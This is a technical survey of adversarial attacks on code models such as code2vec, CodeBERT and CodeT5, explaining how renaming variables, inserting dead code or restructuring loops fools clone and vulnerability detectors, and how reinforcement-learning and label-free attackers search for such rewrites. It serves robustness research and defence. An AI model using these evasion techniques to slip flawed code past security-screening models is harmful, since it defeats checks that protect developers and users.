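# Adversarial examples for code models from reinforcement learning and other label-free methods

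## Code models and inputs that mislead them

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and classifies, summarises, translates, repairs or completes it. Its answer can change when someone rewrites a program without changing what the program does, for example by renaming a variable. If the new answer is wrong and the correct answer has not changed, the rewritten program is an adversarial example. Researchers call such a rewrite a semantics-preserving transformation, and they call the model under attack the victim model.

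Since about 2019, researchers have built software that looks for such inputs automatically. Most of it starts a new search for each program. A smaller share uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. This kind of software can work from the target model's outputs alone and doesn't need examples of successful attacks.

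*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on code models into poisoning attacks, which tamper with training; privacy attacks, which extract information from a model; and evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model. Adversarial examples belong to the evasion category.

### The tasks

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines ten tasks and fourteen public datasets into one benchmark. Five of these tasks recur in work on adversarial examples.

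| Task | Input and output | Data in CodeXGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | Two code fragments; whether they do the same thing | About 900,000 training pairs from 9,134 Java fragments |
| Defect detection | One function; whether it contains a vulnerability | 27,318 hand-labelled C functions from two open-source projects |
| Summarisation | One function; a comment in natural language | About 908,000 training functions in six languages |
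| Translation | A function in Java or C#; its counterpart in the other language | 11,800 function pairs from projects that exist in both languages |
| Repair, also called refinement | A faulty Java function; the corrected function | About 98,000 training examples |

Clone detection and defect detection have two possible answers, so a wrong prediction is easy to recognise. Summaries and translations vary in quality, so the experimenter has to choose how bad one must be to count as a failure.

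### The usual victims

The older models that these attacks target are mostly recurrent and tree-based networks. A recurrent network processes a program as a sequence of tokens, which are the names, keywords and symbols that make it up. A tree-based network works from the abstract syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from the program text. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ASTNN, which splits a large syntax tree into small trees for individual statements and then runs a recurrent network over them.

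From 2020 on, researchers turned to pretrained Transformers, the architecture that also underlies large language models. They first train the network on large amounts of unlabelled code, using exercises whose answers come from the code itself. Then they fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller labelled set for one task. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) pretrained CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, on 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in six programming languages. In one exercise, they hid 15 per cent of the tokens and trained the network to restore them. In another, simple language models replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives, and the network learned to tell the originals from the replacements.

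*GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) feeds the network a data-flow graph along with the code. Each edge in the graph records where a variable's value comes from. Given the line `v = max_value - min_value`, the graph links `v` to the two variables on the right, which is some evidence of what the variable holds even though the name `v` is uninformative. On code search, the task of finding a function that matches an English description, the score rose modestly, from CodeBERT's 0.693 to 0.713.

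CodeT5 pairs an encoder with a decoder, so a single model can both classify code and write it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeT5*, designed its pretraining around identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions. In one task, the model marks which tokens are identifiers. In another, all the identifiers in a piece of code are hidden and the model learns to recover them, an idea that *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) traces to code obfuscation. These are all small models by the standards of 2026, but they remain in use. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), for example, builds on the CodeT5 encoder.

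At least some code models rely heavily on names. Lu and colleagues replaced function and variable names in a Python code-search test with placeholders such as `func` and `arg0`. CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct function's rank in the results) fell from 0.869 to 0.507. Part of that drop is reasonable, because a good name is evidence of what a function is for, and a human searcher would also find the task harder without it. But the placeholders were neutral, and an attacker could choose misleading names.

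### A formal definition

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, state the problem compactly. Let P be a program, M the victim model and y the correct prediction, so that M(P) = y. The attacker wants a program P′ that is semantically equivalent to P and on which the prediction fails:

M(P′) ≠ y

That is a non-targeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one wrong answer y_bad in advance and needs M(P′) = y_bad, which is harder.

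For P′ to count as equivalent to P, Pan and colleagues require it to obey the lexical and syntactic rules of the language and to produce the same output as P on every legal input i, E(i | P′) = E(i | P). No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always produce the same output, so attackers use only kinds of rewrite that they know preserve it.

Without the starting condition, M(P) = y, every program that the victim already got wrong would count as a successful attack.

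Whether P′ has the same correct answer as P depends on the task. In clone detection the answer depends only on what the two fragments do, so it stays the same, but in translation it can change slightly. If someone renames a variable in the Java input, a correct C# output will also contain the new name, and an experimenter who compares it with the old reference translation will penalize the model for a correct translation.

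### One function under two names

Yefet and colleagues use a Java method that sorts an array of integers as their running example. They attack code2vec, a model that breaks a method's body into paths through its syntax tree and predicts the method's name. The code below shows the sorting method before and after a renaming, with comments replacing the loops.

```java
// code2vec predicts: sort (98.54%)
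void f(int[] array) {
    boolean swapped = true;
    // two nested loops; for each position j:
    if (array[j] > array[j+1]) {
        // exchange the neighbours
    }
}

// code2vec predicts: get (99.99%)
void f(int[] mstyleids) {
    boolean swapped = true;
    // two nested loops; for each position j:
    if (mstyleids[j] > mstyleids[j+1]) {
        // exchange the neighbours
    }
}
```

Renaming the variable to `ttypes` instead makes code2vec predict `contains` with 99.97 per cent probability, and renaming it to `possiblematches` makes it predict `indexOf` with 86.99 per cent. The attacker can also leave the existing names alone and declare an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` at the end of the method, which makes code2vec predict `escape` with 100 per cent probability. In three of these four cases, code2vec gives the wrong name a higher probability than it gave the correct name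 before the change, so discarding low-confidence predictions would not have caught those three.

### Why methods from images do not carry over

Adversarial examples first became known through image classifiers. An attacker computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the error fastest. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. The result is still a valid image and looks the same to a person.

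A variable name, by contrast, enters a network as an index into a vocabulary, so it can't change gradually from `array` to `mstyleids`. The gradient with respect to the index is zero almost everywhere. An attacker could instead use the gradient with respect to the name's embedding, the list of numbers the first layer converts it into, and shift the embedding accordingly. But the shifted embedding usually won't match any name, and the nearest real name may not have the desired effect.

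A changed variable name must be a real name, and the program must still parse. The renaming has to reach every occurrence of the variable and must not collide with a name already in use, or the program may stop compiling or do something different. Code also has no equivalent of imperceptible noise, because a person who reads the program can see any change to it. Yefet and colleagues respond by limiting the change to renaming one variable or adding one declaration.

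Their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), keeps the gradient and changes what it applies to. They write the variable's name as a one-hot vector v, which has one entry per name in the vocabulary, a 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. With the model's weights θ fixed, they take a step

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y_bad)

where c is the program, J the loss and η the step size. The minus sign lowers the loss for the wrong answer that the attacker wants. For a non-targeted attack they flip the sign and use the correct answer, v′ = v + η ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y), which pushes the prediction away from y in any direction.

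The vector v′ contains a score for every name in the vocabulary instead of representing a single name. The attacker takes the highest-scoring name, renames the variable throughout the program, and runs the victim model to see whether its prediction has changed. If it hasn't, the attacker repeats the procedure from the new name. Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues tried the two highest-scoring names at each step and went at most two steps deep. The attacker uses the gradient only to choose candidate names and relies on the renaming rules to keep the program valid.

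### What the gradient adds

On methods that code2vec had named correctly, DAMP's non-targeted renaming succeeded 94 per cent of the time. Names picked at random from the vocabulary, with the same number of tries, succeeded about 66 per cent of the time. Most of the success therefore comes from code2vec's general sensitivity to names, and the gradient accounts for the other 28 points or so. When the attack added an unused declaration instead of renaming a variable, the figures were about 78 per cent for DAMP and 45 per cent for random names.

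The headline success rate for targeted attacks, 89 per cent, is the result for `mergeFrom`, the easiest of the ten target names that Yefet and colleagues sampled. For the other nine, success ranged from 17 to 52 per cent. A simple statistical rule, which picks the variable name most strongly associated with the target in the training data, beat DAMP on four of the ten targets, including `mergeFrom`.

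Success also varied with the model attacked. Yefet and colleagues attacked two graph neural networks that fill a blank in a C# program with one of the available variables, and non-targeted success fell to 42 per cent on one and 16 per cent on the other. They suggest several reasons, including the number of possible answers, since code2vec chooses among roughly 200,000 method names and the graph networks among two to five variables. Because the tasks differ, the 16 per cent rate is not directly comparable with the 94 per cent on code2vec.

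DAMP needs gradients, so an attacker must have access to the parameters of the victim model or a similar one. Using a similar model looks doubtful, because the DAMP experiments showed no significant sign that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same data.

### Measuring robustness and improving it

An ordinary test score measures how well a model handles programs as they were originally written. Programmers often rename variables, so a model whose answer changes when variables are renamed is unreliable even when nobody is attacking it. Attacks measure this unreliability by searching for failures that a random sample of test programs may miss. These failures matter more when a model screens code for security, because someone may have a motive to mislead it.

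Developers can also train the model on these adversarial examples with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training. When Yefet and colleagues did this with code2vec, the success rate of non-targeted renaming dropped from 94 to about 31 per cent. Training took about three times as long, and the model lost some accuracy on ordinary code. On methods that the original model had named correctly, the retrained model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 95 out of 100.

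Hiding variable names from the model in both training and use defeats every attack that renames variables, but it lowers F1 to about 90. A third defence, which needs no retraining, uses a filter to mask the variable name that fits worst with the other names in the program. It cut the attack's success rate to about 26 per cent and kept F1 near 98. But Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no access to the filter, and an attacker with access could look for names that pass it.

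### From gradients to learned attackers

*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers and describes how attackers came to work without gradients. MHM, from 2020, samples renamings and accepts or rejects each one according to the victim model's output. It succeeded on 46.4 per cent of attempts against a recurrent classifier and 54.7 per cent against ASTNN. ALERT, from 2022, was designed to avoid names like `mstyleids`, which no programmer would choose. It uses CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to generate substitutes that suit the surrounding code, then searches among them.

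QMDP, an attack by Tian and colleagues, changes a program's structure instead of its names. It can apply several kinds of change at many places, so there are very many possible combinations. Tian and colleagues treated the attack as a Markov decision process, a chain of choices in which each depends only on the current state, and applied Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each choice. Reinforcement learning is still unusual in attacks on code models. Pan and colleagues' 2026 survey lists 17 evasion attacks and describes only one as using it.

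## What the attacker may query, and what "without labels" means

An attack that works without gradients still needs information from the victim model, and often from the experimenter too. The terms "black-box" and "unsupervised" don't specify what information it needs. A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and capabilities, and Yang and colleagues consider it pivotal for judging the risk an attack poses in practice. Two of these assumptions vary a great deal among attacks on code models: what the victim model returns when queried, and who supplies the correct answers.

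### What the victim model returns

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use the gradient to score every possible name at once, as DAMP does. An attacker without them has black-box access, but that term covers several different situations.

Some attacks have both white-box and black-box versions. CARROT renames identifiers or inserts dead code (code that doesn't affect what the program does), choosing its changes either with the gradient or at random. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) presents a black-box attack and therefore compares it with CARROT's random renaming, which it also describes as the strongest variant against Transformers. A results table that lists only the name CARROT doesn't show which version was used.

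An attacker can also use gradients from a model other than the target. *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* studies whether adversarial examples made with full access to small code models also mislead large language models. This attacker doesn't need the target's gradients, but does need an open model that fails on the same inputs.

Confidence scores are the most informative kind of black-box output. Suppose a clone detector gives the answer "clone" a probability of 0.97, and after one renaming the probability drops to 0.71. The answer is still "clone", but the attacker now knows that the renaming helped and can build on it. A reinforcement learning attacker can receive a reward after every such step. An attacker can also use scores to decide where to make a change. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) hides one token at a time, measures how far the victim model's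 scores fall, and then concentrates on the tokens that matter most. The paper describes access to output probabilities as standard black-box access, but its ranking of tokens wouldn't work on a service that returns only its final answer.

If the detector returns only the predicted label, the attacker in the example sees "clone" both before and after the renaming. It can't tell a useful change from a useless one until the label flips, so a reinforcement learning attacker may take many steps with no sign of progress. CloneGen, the attacker in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), has this problem because the detector tells it only whether two programs are clones. To give it more feedback, its reward includes a small penalty that is larger when a step barely changes the program's text. CloneGen gets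 its labels from a surrogate detector, so it can learn without querying the detector it will eventually attack.

Generated text, such as a summary or a translation, can change by degrees, so it contains more information than a label. But to turn it into a number, the attacker needs another text to compare it with.

The same attack can have different access to different victim models. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give their attack, STRIKE, class probabilities when the victim is a classifier, but only the generated text when the victim writes summaries. A difference in STRIKE's success rates between the two tasks could therefore be due to the difference in access as well as the difference in victims.

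### Four things an attack can do without

"Without labels" can mean any of the following, and an attack can satisfy one and fail another.

- The attacker has no examples of successful attacks to imitate. A supervised attacker would learn from pairs, each an original program and a rewritten version that misled the victim, and to get those pairs somebody would first have to run another attack.
- The attacker trains without ground-truth task labels. Nobody tells it whether a training function really contains a defect, or what a good summary of it would be.
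- The attacker has no ground-truth label for the program it is attacking. This matters even for an attack with no training phase, since most searches need to know which answer they are moving away from.
- The attacker has no programs from another class to borrow from. An attack on a defect detector might otherwise copy features from clean functions into a defective one.

The first of these is the easiest to meet, and an untrained search meets it automatically. It is also the only one that follows from using reinforcement learning. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), for example, trains an attacker on feedback from language models that answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the second task, it reports cutting the victim's accuracy to 2 per cent within 20 queries. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, so the evaluation needed labels even if the attacker learned without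 them.

The table compares five attacks on code models. "Unclear" means that the published description fits either answer.

| Attack | Examples of successful attacks | True labels while the attacker trains | True labels during the attack | Programs from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | Not needed | Unclear | Unclear | Not needed |
| CloneGen | Not needed | Only to train the surrogate | Not needed | Not needed |
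| CodeAttack | Not needed | No training phase | Unclear | Not needed |
| CODA | Not needed | No training phase | Needed | Needed |
| STRIKE | Not needed | No training phase | Needed | Not needed |

Chen and colleagues report that CARL starts from a CodeBERT trained to fill in hidden tokens and learns from rewards for attack effectiveness and the quality of the changed code. A reward for effectiveness could compare the victim's new output with the correct answer or with the victim's own earlier output, but only the second comparison is label-free.

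CloneGen's attacker never handles a task label, but its surrogate learned clone detection from labelled data. Zhang and colleagues use OJClone, a collection of 52,000 programs in 104 folders, each with 500 solutions to one programming problem. The folders provide the labels, since solutions from the same folder count as clones.

For CodeAttack the difficulty lies in one formula. The search stops when the quality of the victim's output has dropped far enough:

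Q(M(P)) − Q(M(P′)) ≥ φ

Here Q measures quality and φ is the required drop in quality. As written, Q takes only the victim's output, not a reference. But when Jha and Reddy evaluate the attack, they compute quality by comparing the output with the ground truth. If the search uses the same measure, it uses labels. The step that ranks tokens doesn't need labels. Jha and Reddy refer there to the "correct" output token, but they define it as the victim's highest-scoring token.

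### Using the victim's first answer instead

Many attacks take the true label as an input. In the attack script *CodeBERT-Attack / oj-attack / main_attack.py*, the same variable `y` goes to the MHM search as `label` and to the search for vulnerable identifiers as `ground_truth_label`. An attacker without labels can put the victim's own first answer in that place and run the rest of the program as before. The goal then changes from M(P′) ≠ y to

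M(P′) ≠ M(P)

This substitution is reasonable because, in a classification task such as defect detection, P and P′ have the same correct answer. If the model gives them different answers, at least one is wrong, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct answer.

Without labels, the tester doesn't know which answer is wrong. The glossary in Chen and colleagues' review defines a "source label" as the model's original prediction, but an untargeted attack as one that moves the prediction away from the correct class. The source label and the correct class are the same only when the original prediction was correct.

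With two classes, if the model's first answer is wrong, any change of answer corrects it. This is a practical concern in vulnerability prediction. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, fine-tuned three models for the task, and all of them scored just under 64 per cent on a test set of 2,732 functions. For the CodeBERT model, that means about 1,742 correct first answers and 990 wrong ones. Suppose a label-free attack changes half of the answers in each group. That gives 1,366 apparent successes, but in 495 of them the rewriting corrected the model. The success rate would be 50 per cent, the same as on the correct answers alone. If wrong answers are easier to change, which is plausible when the model is less sure of them, the success rate will also be too high.

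The same mistake also affects training. A policy rewarded for any change of answer gets the same reward for correcting the victim as for misleading it. If someone later retrains the victim on the rewritten programs, using its first answers as labels, some labels will repeat the victim's errors. This hardly matters on tasks where the victim is nearly always right. For example, Tian and colleagues' CodeBERT model for functionality classification, which sorts programs by the problem they solve, was 98 per cent accurate.

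One solution is to enforce the starting condition M(P) = y, which requires the true labels only once, before the attack starts. Tian and colleagues do this, so a changed answer in their experiments is always wrong.

CloneGen instead creates its own labels by pairing each program with a rewritten version of itself, then tests whether a detector recognises the two as clones. The correct answer is always yes, provided that the rewriting preserved the program's behaviour. By contrast, Duan and colleagues take a labelled pair from a benchmark and change only one program, so they need the label to know the correct answer. Because CloneGen's pairs are always meant to be clones, it can find only missed clones, not false alarms, where a detector takes two unrelated programs for clones.

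### Reference texts are labels too

In summarisation and translation, the labels are texts. Experimenters usually score the victim's output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with a reference text, or with CodeBLEU, a version for code. If the reference is the benchmark's correct answer, a reward computed from such a score uses a label, even if the attacker never sees a class label.

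STRIKE's attack score makes this easy to see. The search tries to lower

A(P) = p(y | P) for classification,

A(P) = BLEU-4(M(P), s) for summarisation,

where p is the victim's probability for the true label y, s is the benchmark's reference summary, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words. Duan and colleagues write that the attacker derives these scores solely from the victim's observable outputs. The probabilities and the generated summary do come from the victim, but y and s come from the benchmark. Elsewhere in their September 2026 paper they are open about this. They say that the evaluator holds the labels and reference summaries, and that their main aim is controlled robustness testing and improvement, not a fully label-free attack on a real service.

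Using the labels is reasonable for someone who tests a model on a labelled benchmark, since they are already there and ignoring them would only make the search less precise. It becomes a problem when the tester wants to use code that has no references, or to train a policy on a large amount of such code. Whoever wrote a function can easily write a line about what it does, but producing thousands of these references takes a lot of work.

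A label-free method could reward the attacker for reducing the overlap between the victim's new output and its old one, measured as BLEU(M(P′), M(P)). I expect this signal to be noisy. If the victim first writes "sorts the array in ascending order" and then "arranges the elements from smallest to largest", the two summaries barely overlap although both are correct. Scoring against a human-written reference has the same weakness, but at least the reference is a correct description. The victim's first summary may have been poor, in which case a large change could be an improvement.

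### CODA borrows its changes from another class

CODA, an attack by Tian and colleagues, shows how labelled programs can help an attacker. (QMDP, also led by a researcher named Tian, is a different attack.) CODA uses the victim's probabilities for the program under attack to find the second most likely class, assuming that the prediction will change to that class most easily. It then collects training programs from that class that the victim classifies correctly. From a random sample of 256, it keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack, measuring similarity with all identifiers blanked out.

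CODA first makes the program's structure more like that of the reference programs, for instance by turning `for` loops into equivalent `while` loops if the references mostly use `while`. Then it replaces the program's identifiers with identifiers from the references, starting with the pairs closest in meaning.

In Tian and colleagues' example, CodeBERT recognises a sorting function with 96.52 per cent probability. The reference function checks for palindromes and uses `while` loops and variables called `t` and `len`. CODA rewrites the sorting function's `for` loops as `while` loops and renames its variables `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`. The function still sorts, but CodeBERT now classifies it as a palindrome checker with 90.88 per cent probability.

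CODA uses the references to choose its search direction, which saves queries to the victim. During the renaming, it calls the victim only to check whether the attack has worked. Against the CodeBERT models, it made about 66 per cent fewer calls per program than CARROT and 79 per cent fewer than ALERT. But someone also has to run the victim on the training programs to find which ones it classifies correctly, and an outsider may not have the training set. Duan and colleagues' threat model, for example, rules out access to private training data.

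An attacker without labels could perhaps query a victim classifier on many programs and sort them by its predicted classes. The classifier would get some wrong, and Tian and colleagues' filter is meant to remove this noise.

That workaround has no obvious counterpart for generation, so CODA as designed cannot attack an unlabelled summarisation or translation task. A summariser has no second most likely class, and almost every function has its own summary, so no group of programs shares the "other" answer. Tian and colleagues apply CODA only to classification and leave generation for future work. Duan and colleagues say it doesn't extend easily to generative tasks because it needs class labels.

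## Choosing code changes that keep a program's behaviour

An attacker can find only the adversarial examples that its permitted changes can produce. If it can only rename variables, it will never discover that the victim model fails when a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop. And if a permitted change sometimes breaks programs, some of the attacker's successes will be false, because the correct answer may have changed along with the code.

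### The main kinds of change

Most attacks draw on the same few kinds of rewrite.

| Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `int buffer = 0;` | `int queue = 0;` |
| Inserting dead code | `x = 1;` | `x = 1; if (false) { int k = 0; }` |
| Swapping loop forms | `for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) { f(i); }` | `i = 0; while (i < 10) { f(i); i++; }` |
| Splitting declarations | `int b = 0;` | `int b; b = 0;` |
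| Rewriting constants | `8` | `(20 - 12)` |
| Reordering independent statements | `a = b + 10; c = d + 10;` | `c = d + 10; a = b + 10;` |

All of these changes are safe only under certain conditions. Renaming a local variable is the easiest to get right, but renaming a field or function can break code outside the snippet that uses the old name. ALERT, the attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), therefore renames only local variables that the snippet defines and initialises.

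Splitting a declaration into a declaration and a separate assignment is harmless for an ordinary local variable. But C initialises `static int calls = 0;` only once, so if the assignment becomes a separate statement, the function resets the counter every time it runs. An attacker who replaces the constant 8 with `(20 - 12)` has to keep the brackets, since `2 * (20 - 12)` is 16 and `2 * 20 - 12` is 28. Dead code has to compile even though it never runs. CloneGen inserts `if (0) return 0;`, which a C++ compiler rejects in a function that returns nothing.

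CloneGen has 15 such operators. Besides the kinds in the table, it can turn `i++` into `i = i + 1`, reverse a comparison from `a < b` to `b > a`, and replace a `switch` with a chain of `if` statements. Zhang and colleagues chose small rewrites over existing obfuscators (programs that make code hard to read) partly because a developer can more easily trace a model's failure to a small change.

They also reason about which changes affect which kinds of detector, but do not measure this. Four of the operators (rewriting `do` loops, replacing `switch`, splitting declarations and adding dead code) should severely alter every common representation of a program: its tokens, its syntax tree, the graph of the order in which statements can run, and the graph of which statements depend on which. Renaming leaves the structure of all four intact. This suggests that an attacker limited to renaming tests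 only part of what a structure-based model relies on.

### Several changes in a row

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define a general attacker that they call a k-adversary. It may apply up to k transformations in sequence, each to the result of the one before. Some transformations also need a parameter, such as the new name for a variable. If q is a sequence of transformations with their parameters, q(P) is the program that results from applying them all to P. The attacker looks for

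max L(q(P), y) over all q ∈ Qᵏ

where L is the victim's loss, y the correct answer and Qᵏ the set of permitted sequences of length k. Strictly speaking, each sequence has exactly k steps, but if the permitted transformations include one that does nothing, the definition covers shorter sequences too. Finding the best sequence is PSPACE-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

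Their implementation tries sequences of transformations with the parameters left blank, then uses gradients to fill in the blanks, so it is not a black-box attack. But the definition of a k-adversary doesn't depend on gradients, so an attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also be one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried eight transformations on two models that predict the name of a Java method. One is a recurrent network that reads tokens. The other, code2seq, works from paths through the syntax tree, as code2vec does. Their F1 scores before the attack were 37.8 and 41.4. The table shows how many points each model lost when the attacker could use only one transformation, once.

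| Transformation | Token model | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap the method body in `try` and `catch` | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Add dead code | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop by one step | 0.0 | 0.4 |

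A test that only renamed one local variable per method would have made both models look fairly robust. The strongest transformations add new tokens, and much of their effect comes from the choice of those tokens. Wrapping the body in `try` and `catch` lowered the token model's score by 9.4 points, but by only 2.5 when the caught exception had a random name.

When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the eight transformations for each method, the token model's F1 fell to 23.3 and code2seq's to 24.6. With five transformations in a row, they fell to 11.5 and 15.5. Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled only ten of the 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five, so a full search would probably lower F1 further. The extra drop may be small, since sampling fifty sequences instead of ten lowered F1 only from 29.7 to 27.4 on a model they had trained to resist such attacks.

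They count the inserted print statement as semantics-preserving, but it isn't under the strict definition of equivalence, because the program now prints an extra line. This hardly matters for predicting a method's name. In one of their examples, code2seq correctly names a method `indexOfTarget`, then switches to `search` after someone adds logging statements, even though the first name is still correct. Counting such a change as semantics-preserving would be harder to justify in clone detection.

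### One bit for each place

In the experiments on method names, the software picked the variable to rename at random. CloneGen also encodes where each change goes. It scans a program for every place where one of its 15 operators could apply and assigns each place one bit, which is 1 if the change should be made there and 0 if not.

Zhang and colleagues work through a short C program that calculates how many banknotes of 100, 50, 20, 10, 5 and 1 make up a given amount. It has 5 variables, 4 `for` loops, 4 comparisons, 4 increments such as `i++`, 1 update of the form `b[k] += 1`, 18 constants, 2 declarations, 5 blocks that could take dead code and 2 groups of statements whose order could change. The other operators have nowhere to apply and get no bits. The length of the vector is therefore

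5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 18 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 45

and there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to fill it in, one of which is the original program. (The published table prints six bits for the five variables, apparently a slip, since the total of 45 uses five.) In the example vector, the bits for the four `for` loops are 1111, so all four become `while` loops, while the single 0 for `b[k] += 1` leaves that statement as it was.

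The true number of variants is larger than 2⁴⁵, because a renaming bit records whether a variable gets a new name but not which name, and a constant can become any of many sums or differences. Changes can also create places for other changes. The banknote program starts with no `while` loops but has four once its `for` loops are converted, and a second pass could rewrite those. Even 2⁴⁵ variants of this program, which is about a dozen lines long, are far too many to try one by one.

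### Three rewrites that can break a program

Zhang and colleagues write that all their operators are guaranteed to preserve a program's semantics, and they support this with a formal rule for each operator. The failures below come from analysing the published rules, not from reported findings. CloneGen's software may contain safeguards that the rules leave out.

The operator Op2 turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop by moving the increment to the end of the body. This keeps the program's behaviour unless the body contains `continue`, which would then skip the increment.

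```c
// before: adds 0, 1, 3 and 4
for (i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
}

// after: never ends
i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
    i++;
}
```

In a `for` loop, `continue` jumps to the increment, so `i` goes from 2 to 3. In the new loop, it jumps past the increment to the test, so `i` stays at 2 and the program hangs. The reverse operator, Op3, doesn't have this problem because it turns `while (E)` into `for (; E; )`, which has no increment to skip.

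A `do` loop runs its body once before it tests the condition. Op4 reproduces this by placing one copy of the body before an ordinary `while` loop, which can leave a `break` in that copy outside its loop.

```c
// before
do {
    x = next();
    if (x < 0) break;
    total += x;
} while (total < 100);

// after
{
    x = next();
    if (x < 0) break;   // no longer inside this loop
    total += x;
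}
while (total < 100) {
    x = next();
    if (x < 0) break;
    total += x;
}
```

If this code isn't inside another loop, the first `break` has no loop to leave and the program won't compile. If it is inside one, the program compiles, but a negative number now ends the outer loop. A `continue` in the first copy causes the same kind of problem.

Op7, which replaces a `switch` with `if` statements, has a related weakness. C programmers normally end each case with `break`, and the rule copies that `break` into the `if` body along with the rest of the case. If a case has no `break`, the original `switch` runs on into the next case, but the `if` chain stops after one. The rule as written therefore works only when the matching case ends in another exit, such as `return`, or is the last case and has no `break`.

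**A missing answer.** Op15 deletes comments and print statements. Zhang and colleagues say that it removes only debugging hints and intermediate results, but the formal rule identifies these as `printf` calls with constant arguments. Consider a program that decides whether a year is a leap year:

```c
if (leap) printf("yes");
else printf("no");
```

Both arguments are constants, so the rule allows removing both calls, after which the program prints nothing. This could matter a lot for CloneGen, because the answer to programming problems like those in OJClone is often a fixed word.

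When a rewrite breaks a program in one of these ways, the original and the new version are no longer clones. A detector that labels them "not a clone" is then correct, but the experiment counts the result as a successful attack. An attacker that learns from rewards is also rewarded for the broken program, so training may lead it to use the operators that cause the damage more often. How often rewrites break programs in CloneGen's data depends on how many of those programs contain these patterns, which can't be determined from the rules alone.

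### What each check can catch

| Check | Typical error it finds | Typical error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | An unclosed bracket | A `break` outside any loop |
| Compiling | A `break` outside any loop; an undeclared variable | A loop that never ends |
| Dependency analysis | A statement moved ahead of one whose result it needs | Two print statements in the wrong order |
| Running tests | A hang, or a different output | A difference that the test inputs don't trigger |

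The table lists the checks roughly from weak to strong, although dependency analysis mainly helps with reordering and can't replace a compiler. All three broken rewrites above would pass a parser. A compiler would reject the stray `break` in the simplest case, but would accept the endless loop and the silent leap-year program. Running each of those two programs once on a suitable input would expose both faults.

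Dependency analysis also varies in depth. CloneGen reorders statements only if they have no data or control dependency, and Zhang and colleagues call the necessary analysis fast and easy. But they also say the transformations use only lexical analysis. In a lexical analysis, `*p = 1;` and `x = y;` look independent because they share no variable names, but if `p` points to `y`, swapping them changes `x`.

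Some experiments also measure how similar the original and changed code are in a model's embedding space. This doesn't check behaviour, because changing `<` to `<=` can make a loop run once too often, yet the embedding may barely change.

OJClone's programs are complete solutions, so researchers could run the original and changed versions on the same inputs and compare their output. Many other benchmarks contain isolated functions, which depend on types and functions that the dataset doesn't include.

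### Where STRIKE could run the programs

STRIKE needs checks more than a rule-based attack does, because it uses a large language model to write the structural changes. The model may insert up to four lines of dead code, rewrite a control structure or reorder statements, and it is instructed to preserve behaviour. A parser discards output with syntax errors. Duan and colleagues also require reordered code to contain the same statements, with none moved ahead of a statement it visibly depends on.

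An attack counts as successful only if the final program passes another check, which has a separate test for each kind of change. Inserted code must not assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere. Renaming must be consistent and must not cause a name collision. The test for control structures compares the conditions, the statements in the body, the increments, and jumps such as `break` and `continue`, because these features cause trouble in CloneGen's rules. If the tests can't establish that the behaviour is the same, the case is marked as unverified and not counted.

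Renaming passed the checks in 99.58 per cent of cases, dead code in 98.72 per cent and reordering in 97.91 per cent. Rewritten control structures had the lowest pass rate, at 92.64 per cent, with 1.83 per cent failing and 5.53 per cent unverified. Duan and colleagues describe these checks as conservative evidence, not proof, of equivalence.

They could run programs for only one of their three tasks, vulnerability detection. They describe its data as the Juliet suite, a collection of C test programs with known flaws. They put each rewritten function back into its source file, left everything else unchanged, then compiled and ran both versions under the same conditions. For a harmless function, both versions had to finish normally with the same output. For a vulnerable one, the new version had to fail in the same category as the original, which is a looser requirement than identical behaviour.

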